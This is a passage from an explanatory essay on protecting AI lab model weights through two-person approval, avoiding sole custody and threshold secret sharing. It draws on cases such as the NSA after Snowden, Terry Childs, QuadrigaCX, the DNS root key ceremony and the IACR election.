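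The second person must also be able to refuse easily. The US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan spent years telling colleagues and supervisors that he thought suicide bombing was justified before he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. None of his superiors began the process of removing him, because it was slow and cumbersome and he was about to transfer to another base. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force each wrongly thought that the other was monitoring his emails with a suspected terrorist.

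The Army case involved a decision about a person's career, which is much weightier than one about a file copy, but both problems can arise with approvals. Approvers will approve requests if refusing means a meeting, a written explanation and an annoyed colleague, while approving takes one click. A lab can require a short reason for either answer, and send refused requests to somebody else for a decision so that Noor does not have to argue with Ines. It can also have one approver confirm the destination and the other the need for the copy, so that neither can assume the other has checked both.

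### The NSA's server rooms

The US National Security Agency (NSA) is the best-documented case of an organisation that tried to introduce two-person controls in a hurry. Between August 2012 and May 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. The agency's director then ordered that access to sensitive information require two people, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The rule was one of 40 measures the agency adopted after the leak.

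In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of its 40 Secure-the-Net initiatives. Congress asked for an audit, and the US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors examined seven initiatives that they considered especially important and visited four sites, in Washington, Texas, Utah and North Carolina. They interviewed staff, read logs and tried to get into server racks. They did not choose the sites by statistical sampling, so their findings cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole agency. The declassified version also has many redactions.

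The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General concluded that the NSA had fully implemented two of the seven measures and partly implemented two more, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. The NSA had not effectively implemented the other three. At the sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the auditors saw unlocked server racks, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. A two-person rule at the door is much less effective if either person can then open any rack while the other is looking elsewhere.

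Government Executive (2017) listed two-person access among four steps that the agency "had implemented", but the audit itself counts that step as only partly done.

The NSA had also been reporting measures as complete when they were not. One was meant to reduce the number of people who could move data on removable drives. The agency did not know how many people could do this, because its manually kept list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 it made everyone apply again, compared the number of applications with an estimate it could not support, and declared a reduction. The number of approved people then rose over the following year.

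NSA officials told the auditors that they had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that no set of measures could remove every insider risk. The auditors accepted both points but still thought the agency should have worked out beforehand what finishing each measure would involve.

In 2018 Nextgov reported that the NSA's inspector general had found two-person access controls still not properly in place at data centres and equipment rooms. ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022) listed the same shortcoming nearly nine years after the leak. These reports show that an agency with a large budget, a strong motive and orders from the top can struggle for years to apply a simple rule in every room, though they do not establish that the rule fails wherever an organisation tries it or that anyone exploited the gaps. A lab's announcement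 that it has adopted two-person control is therefore weak evidence that the control works. A test in which outsiders try to open the racks would provide much better evidence.

### Does it slow research too much?

Researchers object that approvals would burden AI labs more than they would help, since the work involves many small experiments and few of them are dangerous. The hospital study gives some idea of the time needed to check everything. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, and the compulsory checks brought no measurable benefit. Anthropic concedes that security can interfere with productivity and says that creative methods can limit the effect, but it gives no figures.

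The objection holds if everything needs approval. Bunn and Sagan cite an estimate by the security researcher Roger Johnston that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless, absurd, ineffective or harmful. That figure is one specialist's guess, but it is believable that people who meet senseless rules tend to stop following the sensible ones. Anthropic's proposal to cover every system involved in developing a model would run into this problem if a lab required approval for each command. Approving a period of access is much more practical, though the colleague who approves it then sees less of what happens.

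Most of Marek's experiments don't need a second person's approval. He can work on models whose loss would do little harm, and on code that cannot reach the protected weights, as the SL5 draft allows. He needs approval to measure the protected model, and one approval can cover a set of experiments if it specifies the model, the programs, the amount of output and the end date.

Most of the remaining delay comes from waiting for an approver. Reviewing Marek's request may take 12 minutes, but if the approver is in meetings all morning, Marek loses half a day. A lab can fix this by having one person at a time work a two-hour shift as approver, with no other duties. With 20 requests spread over an eight-hour day, one arrives every 24 minutes on average, so the person on duty is busy about half the time and can usually start within minutes. This takes eight hours of skilled staff time a day, a small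 expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and wants to make sure that no one person can copy the result.

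## Codes that only one person knows

In sole custody, only one person knows or holds what is needed to reach an asset, such as a code. The lab cannot enforce a rule that two people must approve the code's use, because the holder can use it without asking. If the holder is missing, the lab cannot use the code. Whether sole custody is sensible depends on what the code opens.

### A PIN, a shared code and an order

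Only the holder of a security key should know its PIN. The PIN unlocks only that key, and if the holder forgets it, the lab issues a new one. Keeping the PIN private also helps the logs show who did what. If three engineers share an account, a log entry shows only that one of them deleted a file. Under NIST's *Restrictions on Use of Shared and Group Accounts*, organisations should consider this "lack of accountability" before they allow such accounts.

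The passphrase that decrypts a lab's weights is different because the weights belong to the lab. If its only holder forgets it, nobody can issue a new one, and nobody can break through good encryption the way a locksmith can drill a safe.

A person can also have sole authority to order something that other people carry out. The US president has this authority over nuclear weapons, under a policy that dates from 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president uses codes from a personal card to prove who is giving the order, and the military then carries it out. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, though officers who doubt its legality may persuade the president to change it. Like Ines's PIN, the codes only prove identity. Unlike a passphrase in someone's memory, the authority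 passes to a successor if the president dies, because it belongs to the office.

The reason for giving one person this authority is speed. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, which might leave the president less than 10 to decide. Some members of Congress and outside analysts accept this for a response to an attack, but argue that the president could consult Congress in less extreme circumstances. A lab's decisions to copy or release weights, by contrast, can almost always wait for a second person. (A chief executive with sole control of powerful AI would raise the problem on a much larger scale.)

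### The case for one holder

The argument for sole custody of a shared code is simple:

1. Each additional person who knows the code is another route by which it can leak.
2. If one person holds the code, everyone knows whom to blame for its misuse.
3. Therefore one holder is safest.

The first premise is true, and official rules reflect it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of National Security Information and Restricted Data in storage* allows only a "minimum number" of authorized people to know the combination of a safe that holds classified material. More holders also mean more work, because another US regulation, on the government's eCFR site, generally requires a new combination whenever someone who knows the old one no longer needs access. If five people hold a code and each stays in the job for two and a half years, the lab has to change it twice a year on average.

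The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule and a similar regulation, FindLaw's *§ 5.1312.25 Storage*, both limit the number of people who hold a combination, but neither sets the minimum at one. The Commission requires a list of the holders' names inside the safe. *§ 5.1312.25 Storage* has agencies record the combination on a standard form, so it can still be retrieved after the people who know it leave.

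The first premise accounts for theft and coercion, since an attacker could bribe or threaten any of the holders. It doesn't account for death or dismissal, which can leave too few people who know the code. To weigh these dangers against each other using invented figures, suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of leaking the code, willingly or not, and a 2% chance of suddenly becoming unavailable or refusing to help.

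| People who each know the whole code | Chance of a leak | Chance that nobody can open the asset | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 2.00% | 3.00% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.04% | 2.03% |
| 3 | 2.97% | Under 0.001% | 2.97% |
| 5 | 4.90% | Almost zero | 4.90% |

If a leak and a lock-out are equally bad, two holders are best. A third increases the risk of a leak far more than it reduces the risk of a lock-out. If the lab considers a leak more than about twice as bad, one holder is better than two, so the argument for sole custody has some merit. Its weakness is that it assumes every holder must know the whole code, which threshold schemes avoid by dividing the secret. The calculation also assumes that holders fail independently, which would not be true of two founders on the same flight.

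A sole holder's mistakes are also harder to catch. Someone who mistypes a new passphrase while setting it may not find out until the lab needs it. With a safe, a sensible precaution is for two people to try the new combination before anyone closes the door.

The second premise is a good reason for personal PINs but a poor one for sole custody. Several people can hold a code and still be accountable if each must log in under their own name before using it. A NIST control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Individual Authentication With Group Authentication*, requires this for shared accounts. Sole custody can also put the blame on the wrong person. If malicious software on the holder's laptop records the passphrase and a thief uses it, colleagues will suspect the holder, who may be unable to prove otherwise because nobody else was supposed to know it. If the holder is the thief and also controls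 the logs, the lab may have no evidence.

### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

In 2008, San Francisco was locked out of the controls of its computer network for 12 days because one engineer would not reveal the passwords. The California Court of Appeal describes how this happened in *P. v. Childs* (2013).

Terry Childs was the city's principal network engineer. From 2005 he built FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network for city departments. At first both he and his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, had the password. When Ybanez returned in spring 2007 after many months on another assignment, the password no longer worked and the backup settings were gone from a shared server. Childs refused to give him access, fearing that Ybanez would give the codes to management if pressed.

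That May, a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away without his phone or laptop, and Ybanez could not fix it. Their manager, Herbert Tong, knew that the network now depended on one man. He did not confront Childs because he feared Childs would retaliate by doing less work. He hoped to move him to another project once the network was finished. When Childs took extended leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong later returned it unopened to prove that he had not used the passwords, so he never learned whether they worked.

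Childs also made the network harder to recover by keeping the settings of its main devices only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Anyone who restarted a device to reset its password would erase its settings. In February 2008 he refused a direct instruction from Tong to hand over the passwords. On 9 July managers told him they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords again. He said he no longer had access, then gave them false passwords. Police arrested him on 12 July, and on 21 July he gave the real ones to the mayor through his lawyer.

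The network kept running, but the city could not maintain it, add departments or remove Childs as its administrator. The city also postponed work on a building's power supply for fear of losing the network's settings. It spent $646,000 on consultants and $220,000 on staff time. A jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorized user. The trial court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay more than $1.4 million.

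Childs said he had been protecting the network from managers who were lax about security. He had some grounds for objecting to the July meeting. Other staff were listening on a speakerphone, and three experts testified that giving out a password that way was unwise. But he had not mentioned security at the meeting, and he had weakened the network himself. He had installed modems that let him in without leaving a record, and he had applied to copyright details of the network's design, which put them on public file.

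On appeal he argued that the law applied only to hackers, not to employees with permission to use the system. The court disagreed, holding that the offence can cover an employee who uses authorized access to lock out other lawful users. It accepted that not all misuse of an employer's computer is a crime.

The meeting in July 2008 came fourteen months after the failure that exposed the problem. A second password holder would have helped with ordinary absences, but might not have prevented the lockout, because Childs could change the password and did so that morning. The city also needed to stop one person from removing everyone else's access. Within days of recovering control, the city gave several engineers access and put a backup of the settings on a shared server.

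### QuadrigaCX and the founder's keys

Gerald Cotten, the founder of the Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX, died in India in December 2018. He alone had controlled its customers' cryptocurrency since 2016. The exchange owed more than 76,000 customers C$215 million, and the bankruptcy trustee recovered or identified only C$46 million. Many people believed the rest was out of reach because Cotten had died without passing on the keys.

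Ontario Securities Commission staff investigated for about ten months, and their report, *QuadrigaCX* (2020), concludes that most of the money was gone before the exchange's founder, Gerald Cotten, died.

| What happened to the missing C$169 million | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Cotten lost it trading on his own exchange | 115 |
| Cotten lost it trading on three other exchanges | 28 |
| Cotten spent it on living and travel | 2 |
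| The business lost it, by the staff's estimate | 1 |
| The staff could not trace it | 23 |

Cotten opened accounts under false names and credited them with money that did not exist, in one case C$100 million. He used the fake money to buy customers' real cryptocurrency. When price changes caused him losses, he paid customers' withdrawals out of other customers' deposits.

Sole control made this easy to hide. In early 2016 Cotten gave up trying to list the company on a stock exchange, and his co-founder, finance chief, lawyer and accountants left. The remaining contractors worked remotely on separate tasks. Cotten told one of them that an address was the exchange's offline storage, but it belonged to his own account at another exchange. In 2018 he falsely claimed in an email that customers' funds were in offline "multi-signature" wallets, which need several approvals for a transfer, and customers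 had no way to check.

The Cotten case is much better evidence that a sole keyholder can steal for years than that one might die with the only password, though people often tell it as a warning about the latter. Requiring a second person's approval in 2016 might have stopped Cotten, but he was unlikely to choose an honest person voluntarily. By 2019, anyone else with the keys would have found very little left.

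Quadriga did lose access to some funds in June 2017, while Cotten was alive, when a coding error permanently locked up cryptocurrency worth about C$10 million at the time of the report. The staff did not examine his encrypted devices, so lost keys might account for part of the C$23 million they could not trace. No court or tribunal has tested their findings.

### One engineer and the only copy

Pavel, a hypothetical engineer at a lab of 15 people, has just finished a training run that cost $20 million. To prevent a leak, he encrypts the weights with a passphrase of six words picked at random from a list of 7,776, then deletes every other copy. He tells nobody the passphrase. A machine trying a trillion passphrases a second would need about 3,500 years on average to find the right one.

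If Pavel resigns on good terms, he can hand over the passphrase. Before he leaves, someone else should decrypt the file while he watches, then encrypt it again with a new passphrase, since he may remember the old one. If he dies, or is dismissed and refuses to share the passphrase, the lab has to spend another $20 million and wait months. Closing his account before the dismissal meeting would have stopped the twin brothers from deleting databases, but it does not recover a passphrase, so the lab needs a second way into the file before it has any reason to dismiss him.

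Someone who wants to bribe Pavel for the model needs both the encrypted file and the six words. Output limits and exit searches may stop him from taking the file out, but he could send the words in a text message. If he does get the file out, he can decrypt it without a colleague's approval. A rival that only wants to hurt the lab could instead pay him to say he has forgotten the words, and the lab would struggle to prove he was lying.

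Suppose the chief executive orders the model's release and Pavel refuses to decrypt it because he thinks it would help people make biological weapons. He may be right, and nobody could undo the release, so arguably someone should be able to stop it. But Pavel could also refuse if he were mistaken or wanted a pay rise. He could keep out a safety team that needs to examine the model, or release the model himself when everyone else objects. Under the Childs ruling, an engineer in California who keeps an employer out of its own system may be committing a crime, even with good intentions.

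A lab that wants its staff to be able to stop a dangerous release can give them that power openly by requiring several approvals, protecting people who refuse, and sending disputes to its board. Pavel can then withhold his approval without putting the only copy of the model at risk.

### How it happens without a decision

Many organisations end up with something like Pavel's arrangement by accident, though few labs would choose it. A founder opens the company's cloud account with a personal email address, and three years later the training cluster still depends on that mailbox. An engineer sets up a signing server in a hurry and writes nothing down. Two people share a code, and one of them changes jobs. In both San Francisco and Quadriga, one person was left in sole control after colleagues moved on.

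Software researchers have measured a related problem, dependence on a few people's knowledge. A project's truck factor, or bus factor, is the number of people it would have to lose before it was in serious trouble. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Their program used the history of each file to work out who knew it well enough to maintain it. It then removed the leading authors one by one until fewer than half the files had an author left. In 65% of the projects, removing one or two people was enough.

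The researchers also surveyed the developers, who at least partly agreed in 84% of valid answers that the program had identified the main authors. Only 53% of valid answers were at least partly positive about the truck factor itself. Other samples also show heavy dependence on individuals. *Invisible Labor* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which 57% of projects had a truck factor of one and another 25% had a factor of two. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) looked at different ways of choosing which packages in Python's public software library to support. Depending on the method, between 23.7% and 42.6% of the chosen packages had a single maintainer.

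These are open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, so the percentages may not apply to a lab with salaried staff. Projects can also survive losing a key developer, and the developer may return. *Myth* (2024) cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% left for a year or more. Those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. A newcomer can learn a program by reading its code but can't learn a passphrase that way, so a lab with a high truck factor may still have a file that only one person can open.

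AI-written code may increase dependence on a few people. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) simulated this effect on 24 projects under five scenarios. Of the 120 truck factors, 86 were lower than before, and the median change was a loss of two developers. The study did not observe what happened to real teams.

Labs can also overcount the people who hold a code. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026), which covers almost 5.9 billion code changes, found that treating one person's different names and email addresses as separate people inflated the number of developers by 66.6%. This can make projects look less dependent on individuals than they are. A lab that counts accounts may make the same mistake, since Pavel's ordinary and administrator accounts look like two holders.

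### Drills and enforced leave

A drill finds cases of sole custody more reliably than asking staff who holds which codes, because people forget codes they seldom use. A manager picks an important asset, declares its usual custodian unreachable for the day, and asks someone else to do a real task, such as decrypting a weight file or signing a software release. The code has to be used in the drill because a colleague's written copy or a sealed backup may be out of date. If the lab runs a drill every three months and the second holder's code stops working at a random time in between, the lab will depend on one person for about six weeks on average before it finds out.

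Enforced leave tests many codes at once. Many banks make employees in sensitive jobs take two weeks off in a row, partly because some frauds need daily attention. This works only if the employee cannot log in while away. Cotten ran Quadriga from wherever he was, and boasted in 2018 of having visited 56 countries, so his travels would not have exposed anything. Childs's absence in May 2007 revealed the problem because a department needed help while he was out of reach, but his later absences revealed nothing because nobody needed the passwords. A lab should therefore suspend the absent person's access and schedule some work that normally requires it.

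Staff may take these rules as an accusation. When San Francisco's managers reminded engineers to record their changes to the network, Childs apparently saw it as an attack on his authority. Applying the rules to everyone makes them less personal. They should also cover the founders, who may still have accounts from the company's first weeks that nobody else can open.

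## Dividing a key among several people

Split knowledge means dividing a secret so that no one holder can learn or use it alone. The case for sole custody assumed that every holder must know the whole code, which isn't true when the code is split. The better methods also let a lab recover the secret after a holder dies, resigns or loses a device.

### Why halves are a poor division

Pavel, the hypothetical engineer with the only passphrase to his lab's model, could give up sole custody by splitting a new six-word passphrase with a colleague, so that each holds three words. An outsider would still have to guess all six, but Pavel and his colleague would each have to guess only three. There are about 470 billion ways to choose three words from the list, and the machine that would need 3,500 years for six words can try them all in half a second. Either of them could therefore open the file alone,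 even though the lab wanted to require both.

With a 12-word passphrase, each holder would have to guess six words, which is again hopeless. The lab couldn't guess them either, so it would lose the model if either Pavel or the other holder lost their half.

LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* describes secure division as "all or nothing", whereas each piece of a badly divided secret tells an attacker more. A small change makes the division secure. Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 16, say 13. Pavel gets a random number in that range, 9, and his colleague gets 4. They add their numbers to recover the secret, subtracting 17 if the total is above 16. Either number alone fits all 17 possible secrets equally well, so it doesn't help an attacker guess the right one. However, the lab still loses the secret if either number goes missing.

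### Shamir's threshold scheme

A threshold scheme is a form of split knowledge in which any *k* of *n* holders can recover or use the secret, and fewer cannot. Doing this with padlocks soon becomes impractical. In a textbook puzzle, eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, because each possible group of five must lack the key to a different lock, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

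The cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* replaced the locks with one number per person. (George Blakley independently published a different scheme the same year.) Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point. Three points fix a curve of the form *a* + *bx* + *cx*². In general, *k* points fix a polynomial whose highest power of *x* is *k* − 1. The secret is the constant term, *a*, which is the height of the curve at *x* = 0. Each holder gets one point elsewhere on the curve.

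To divide the secret 13 among five people so that any three can recover it:

1. Choose a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders, here 17. Divide every result by 17 and keep only the remainder.
2. Choose two random numbers from 0 to 16, here 10 and 2. The curve is *f*(*x*) = 13 + 10*x* + 2*x*².
3. Give each holder a number *x* and the value of the curve there.
4. Destroy the formula.

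| Holder (*x*) | 13 + 10*x* + 2*x*² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 113 | 11 |

To recover the secret, the holders multiply each share by a number that depends only on who is present, then add the results. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, so the secret is 3 × 8 − 3 × 7 + 10 = 13. For holders 3, 4 and 5, they are 10, −15 and 6. Holder 4's share is 0, which is as useful as any other share. The sum is 10 × 10 − 15 × 0 + 6 × 11 = 166, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17.

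Suppose holders 1 and 2 meet without a third. They know that the secret is 3 × 8 − 3 × 7, or 3, plus the third holder's share. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. All 17 secrets are still equally likely, so the two know no more than a stranger, and a faster computer would not help them.

The remainders are essential to this. If the lab handed out the undivided totals instead, holders 1 and 2 would have 25 and 41. Knowing that the random numbers were whole and not negative, they could together narrow the secret to 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 or 19. The random numbers must also be truly random, since anyone who could predict them would need fewer shares to recover the secret.

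### Setting it up and keeping it working

The choice of *k* and *n* determines how many holders can block an action as well as how many can take it. When three of five holders are needed, any three can act, and any three can stop the others by withholding their shares. When five of seven are needed, any five can act, but three can still block. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group.

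Some holders can have more shares than others. In Shamir's example, a company requires three shares to sign a cheque and gives each executive one, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. A lab that did the same for its founder would be back to sole custody.

The lab can also replace the shares without changing the secret. If it draws a new curve through 13, such as 13 + 4*x* + 9*x*², the first three holders' shares become 9, 6 and 4. A thief who stole the first two shares last year and the third this year has 8, 7 and 4, and calculates 7 instead of 13. Regular replacement therefore forces a thief to steal three shares between one replacement and the next. But three former holders who kept their old shares can still recover 13, so the lab has to make sure those shares are destroyed or change the secret.

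Shamir's basic scheme assumes that all holders report their shares honestly when they combine them. If the third holder reports 11 instead of 10, the group calculates the key as 14, and only the liar knows to subtract 1 to get the correct key, 13. *Shamir Secret Sharing*, an online explanation of the method, lists extensions that let holders check whether their shares are consistent.

Someone who makes up a passphrase and then splits it still knows the whole passphrase. A machine should instead generate a new key and hand out the shares without showing anyone the whole key.

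### Theft against loss

A threshold scheme can reduce the risks of both theft and loss, which is not possible when one person holds the key or several people hold copies. As an invented example, suppose that over some period each holder has a 2% chance of being compromised, which gives an attacker that holder's share, and each share has a 5% chance of being lost. Assume that all these events are independent.

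| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can get the key | Chance that the lab loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 5% |
| Five holders, each with a full copy | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| All of three | 0.0008% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.12% |

Requiring all three shares makes theft very unlikely, because an attacker must steal every share (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0008%). But all three shares must also survive, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%. The lab therefore has a 14.3% chance of losing the key, nearly three times the 5% chance with one holder.

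If any three of five shares can rebuild the key, an attacker must steal at least three, and the lab is locked out only if it loses at least three. Theft of the key is about 250 times less likely than with one holder, and loss is about 40 times less likely. Shamir recommended this pattern, in which *n* is 2*k* − 1, because the lab can lose *k* − 1 shares and still recover the key, while an attacker who steals another *k* − 1 cannot.

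These figures assume that each share is lost or stolen independently of the others, which can easily fail to hold in an ordinary office. If the five holders keep their shares in the same safe, and there is a 1% chance that a fire destroys it, the chance of losing the key rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If they all use the same password manager, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance of breaking into it, the chance of theft rises from 0.008% to about 0.5%. A manager who can order three of the holders to hand over their shares is as dangerous as a sole holder, so the risk of theft returns to at least 2%.

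The same problem arises when machines hold the shares. *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging*, a blog post, discusses services that protect users' keys by spreading secrets over several servers, and notes that this depends on different parties running the servers. If one administrator controls all of them, splitting a secret protects it from that person no better than storing it on a single server.

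*Kintsugi*, a 2025 FOSDEM talk on recovering lost keys, warned that the friends who hold a person's recovery shares can usually meet behind that person's back and rebuild the whole key. A lab's share holders could do the same to the lab, so it should keep the encrypted file somewhere they can't reach on their own.

### The keys to the internet's root

The best-documented example of divided control is in the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let computers detect forged entries in the root zone, the top level of the system. A single key, the root key-signing key, authenticates the keys that make those signatures. Public Technical Identifiers manages the key under a contract from ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names, and publishes the rules through the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority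 (IANA).

Hardware security modules hold the key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. The operator has held signing ceremonies there since June 2010, usually four a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Each site has seven cryptographic officers, volunteers from the technical community, and three of them must take part before a module will work. Another seven volunteers hold recovery shares. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names all 21 volunteers, who come from 17 countries. None may be directly affiliated with the operator, with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

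A ceremony runs roughly as follows:

1. Two staff members, the safe controllers, open two safes. One contains the officers' smart cards in locked deposit boxes, and the other contains the modules.
2. Each officer unlocks a deposit box with a physical key and takes out a sealed bag containing a card. The officers check seals and serial numbers, as one of them describes in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).
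3. The ceremony administrator follows a written script. An internal witness records every departure from it, and an outside auditor watches.
4. Three cards go into the module one after another, which activates the key. The module then signs the keys that will protect the root zone for the next three months.
5. Enough officers stay in the room until someone switches the module off.

At least four more staff attend, partly so that nobody is alone in either the ceremony room or the safe room. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* says the organisers try to have a fourth officer present in case one of the three cannot continue. They also broadcast ceremonies live and publish the audit footage, for example on IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* page.

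The PIN for every officer's card is 11223344. IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) lists it, so the PIN provides no security, but officers don't have to remember a secret one. The security comes from the safes, the bags, the cameras and the people involved.

The recovery shares, unlike the officers' cards, are for recovering the master key that decrypts the operator's backups of the signing key. A module generates the master key and exports it in seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. The policy forbids any one person or organisation from holding the whole master key while it is in use. Five share holders who met in secret could rebuild it, but they would still need one of the backups, which stay in the safes at the two sites.

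Each share holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. One of the seven places was vacant for a time between 2021 and 2022, but the remaining six people could still have supplied five shares. If three shares were lost, the operator could issue a new set as long as a module still worked, so the signing key would not be lost. In April 2024 the operator replaced two share holders and reissued the cards.

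Despite the three-of-seven rule, the operator can use the officers' cards without them, because the cards never leave its building. If too few officers can travel and a signature is about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes while being filmed. The officers' keys therefore make it hard for the operator to act secretly, but it can still act alone. This is probably the right choice for a public service that must not stop. A lab that wants its outside holders to have a real veto would need to let them take their shares home.

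Replacing such a key is slow because computers all over the world must first add the new one to their trusted keys. The operator generated the current key in April 2024 and put it into use on 11 October 2026. According to Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN reported that the change went as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). If only a lab's own servers check its signatures, the lab can replace its key much faster, and it should practise doing so.

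Labs can reserve ceremonies with a dozen people for the few master keys that protect all the others. Such a ceremony suits a key that signs something four times a year, but it would be impractical for a key that a lab uses every time a server restarts.

### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the people who invented modern cryptography, held an election for three directors and four officers from 17 October to 16 November 2025. Members voted on Helios, an online system that encrypts each vote and adds up the votes without decrypting them individually. Three trustees each held a private key, and all three had to contribute to decrypt the totals.

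One trustee lost their key, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement quoted by Turner in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. The other two trustees had done their part, but the result could not be read without the missing key. The trustee who lost it resigned, and the association annulled the election and held it again from 21 November to 20 December.

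The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to read people's votes or decide the outcome. In the table above, that arrangement has a 14.3% chance of loss. Real trustees may be more careful than the invented ones, but each of them could still make the votes unreadable with one mistake.

For the second vote, the association let any two of the three trustees decrypt the votes. This protects against a lost key but gives up the original aim, because two trustees can now collude. Readers pointed this out in comments on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and one suggested requiring three of five trustees. That would have prevented any two trustees from decrypting the votes while still allowing the association to lose two keys.

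Shamir's scheme was 46 years old by then and well known to cryptologists, but the software was part of the problem. In the podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025), the speakers said that Helios did not yet support decryption by only some of the trustees, although Bernhard, who works on voting systems, was fairly sure that modified versions did. One speaker also said that introducing threshold cryptography had never made anything easier.

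The association lost about a month, but a lab that protected its only copy of a model in the same way would lose the model if one share went missing. The lab could detect a missing share by having every holder decrypt a test file, then replace it while the others still work. If all three shares are required, this test helps only if the lab also has an unencrypted copy of the model or another way to recover the key.

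### The moment when the key is whole

In Shamir's example, a company signs a cheque by putting three executives' cards into a machine, which rebuilds the signing key, uses it and destroys it. The machine holds no secret before the cards go in, so Shamir reasoned that it didn't need protection from inspection, but it does need protection from tampering. If Ines, the engineer who maintains the lab's software, has altered the machine to save the rebuilt key, she has a complete copy and can use it from then on without anyone's approval. The executives may never find out, because the cheque is still signed correctly.

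A hardware quorum avoids rebuilding the key. The module keeps the whole key inside and uses it only when enough cards are presented, as the root-zone modules do with the officers' cards. Nobody holds the key or even a piece of it, but the lab has to trust the module's maker and whoever can change its settings. If one administrator can change "three of seven" to "one of seven", anyone with that administrator's login needs only one card to use the key.

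With a threshold signature, the whole key need not exist anywhere, even inside a module. Each holder uses a share to produce part of a signature, and anyone can combine the parts. In the door-card example, a card with the secret 7 answered the challenge 5 with 14. That secret could be split between two holders by giving one the number 3 and the other the number 4, which add up to 7.

- The first holder multiplies three 5s to get 125, which leaves a remainder of 26 after division by 33.
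- The second multiplies four 5s to get 625, which leaves 31.
- Anyone can multiply 26 by 31 to get 806, which leaves 14.

The answer is the same as before, but neither holder revealed a share and no machine reassembled the 7. This toy version needs both holders. Practical schemes combine the idea with Shamir's curve so that any *k* of *n* holders can sign. In some, the holders also create their shares jointly, so the key is never whole, even at the start. Decryption can work similarly. Each of the cryptologists' trustees had to supply a "decryption share" calculated from a private key.

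Threshold signatures suit approvals of software releases and access list changes, where the lab needs a signature but nobody needs to see the key. Each holder must still check what they are signing, because a bad release can also receive a valid signature. The lab should also keep its own record of who took part, because the finished signature may not show which holders produced it.

### What a divided key cannot protect

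None of these methods keeps model weights encrypted while a model runs in the ordinary way, because the chips have to multiply the decrypted numbers. If a lab divides its decryption key among five custodians and then loads the weights onto 200 servers that answer questions day and night, an administrator who controls one of those servers may be able to copy the weights from its memory without contacting any custodian. Someone who only wants to use the model doesn't need the weights, just an account that can send it prompts.

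Better chips would shrink this gap. In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for weights to arrive encrypted at the AI chip, which alone would decrypt them and would encrypt them again before the rest of the server could read anything. The weights would still be unencrypted in the chip's memory while it computes, so the draft also requires protection against tampering there. Current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the draft, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the server's main processor instead of on the AI chip itself. Ascend-CC, which does without the main processor's protection, is a research design from 2024.

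Restarts create a more ordinary weakness. If some of the 200 servers fail every day, the lab will let a module release the key automatically to any approved server running approved software, rather than call three custodians for each restart. That is reasonable, but anyone who can add a server to the approved list can then obtain the weights without any shares. The three-of-five rule should therefore cover changes to the lists of approved servers and approved software.

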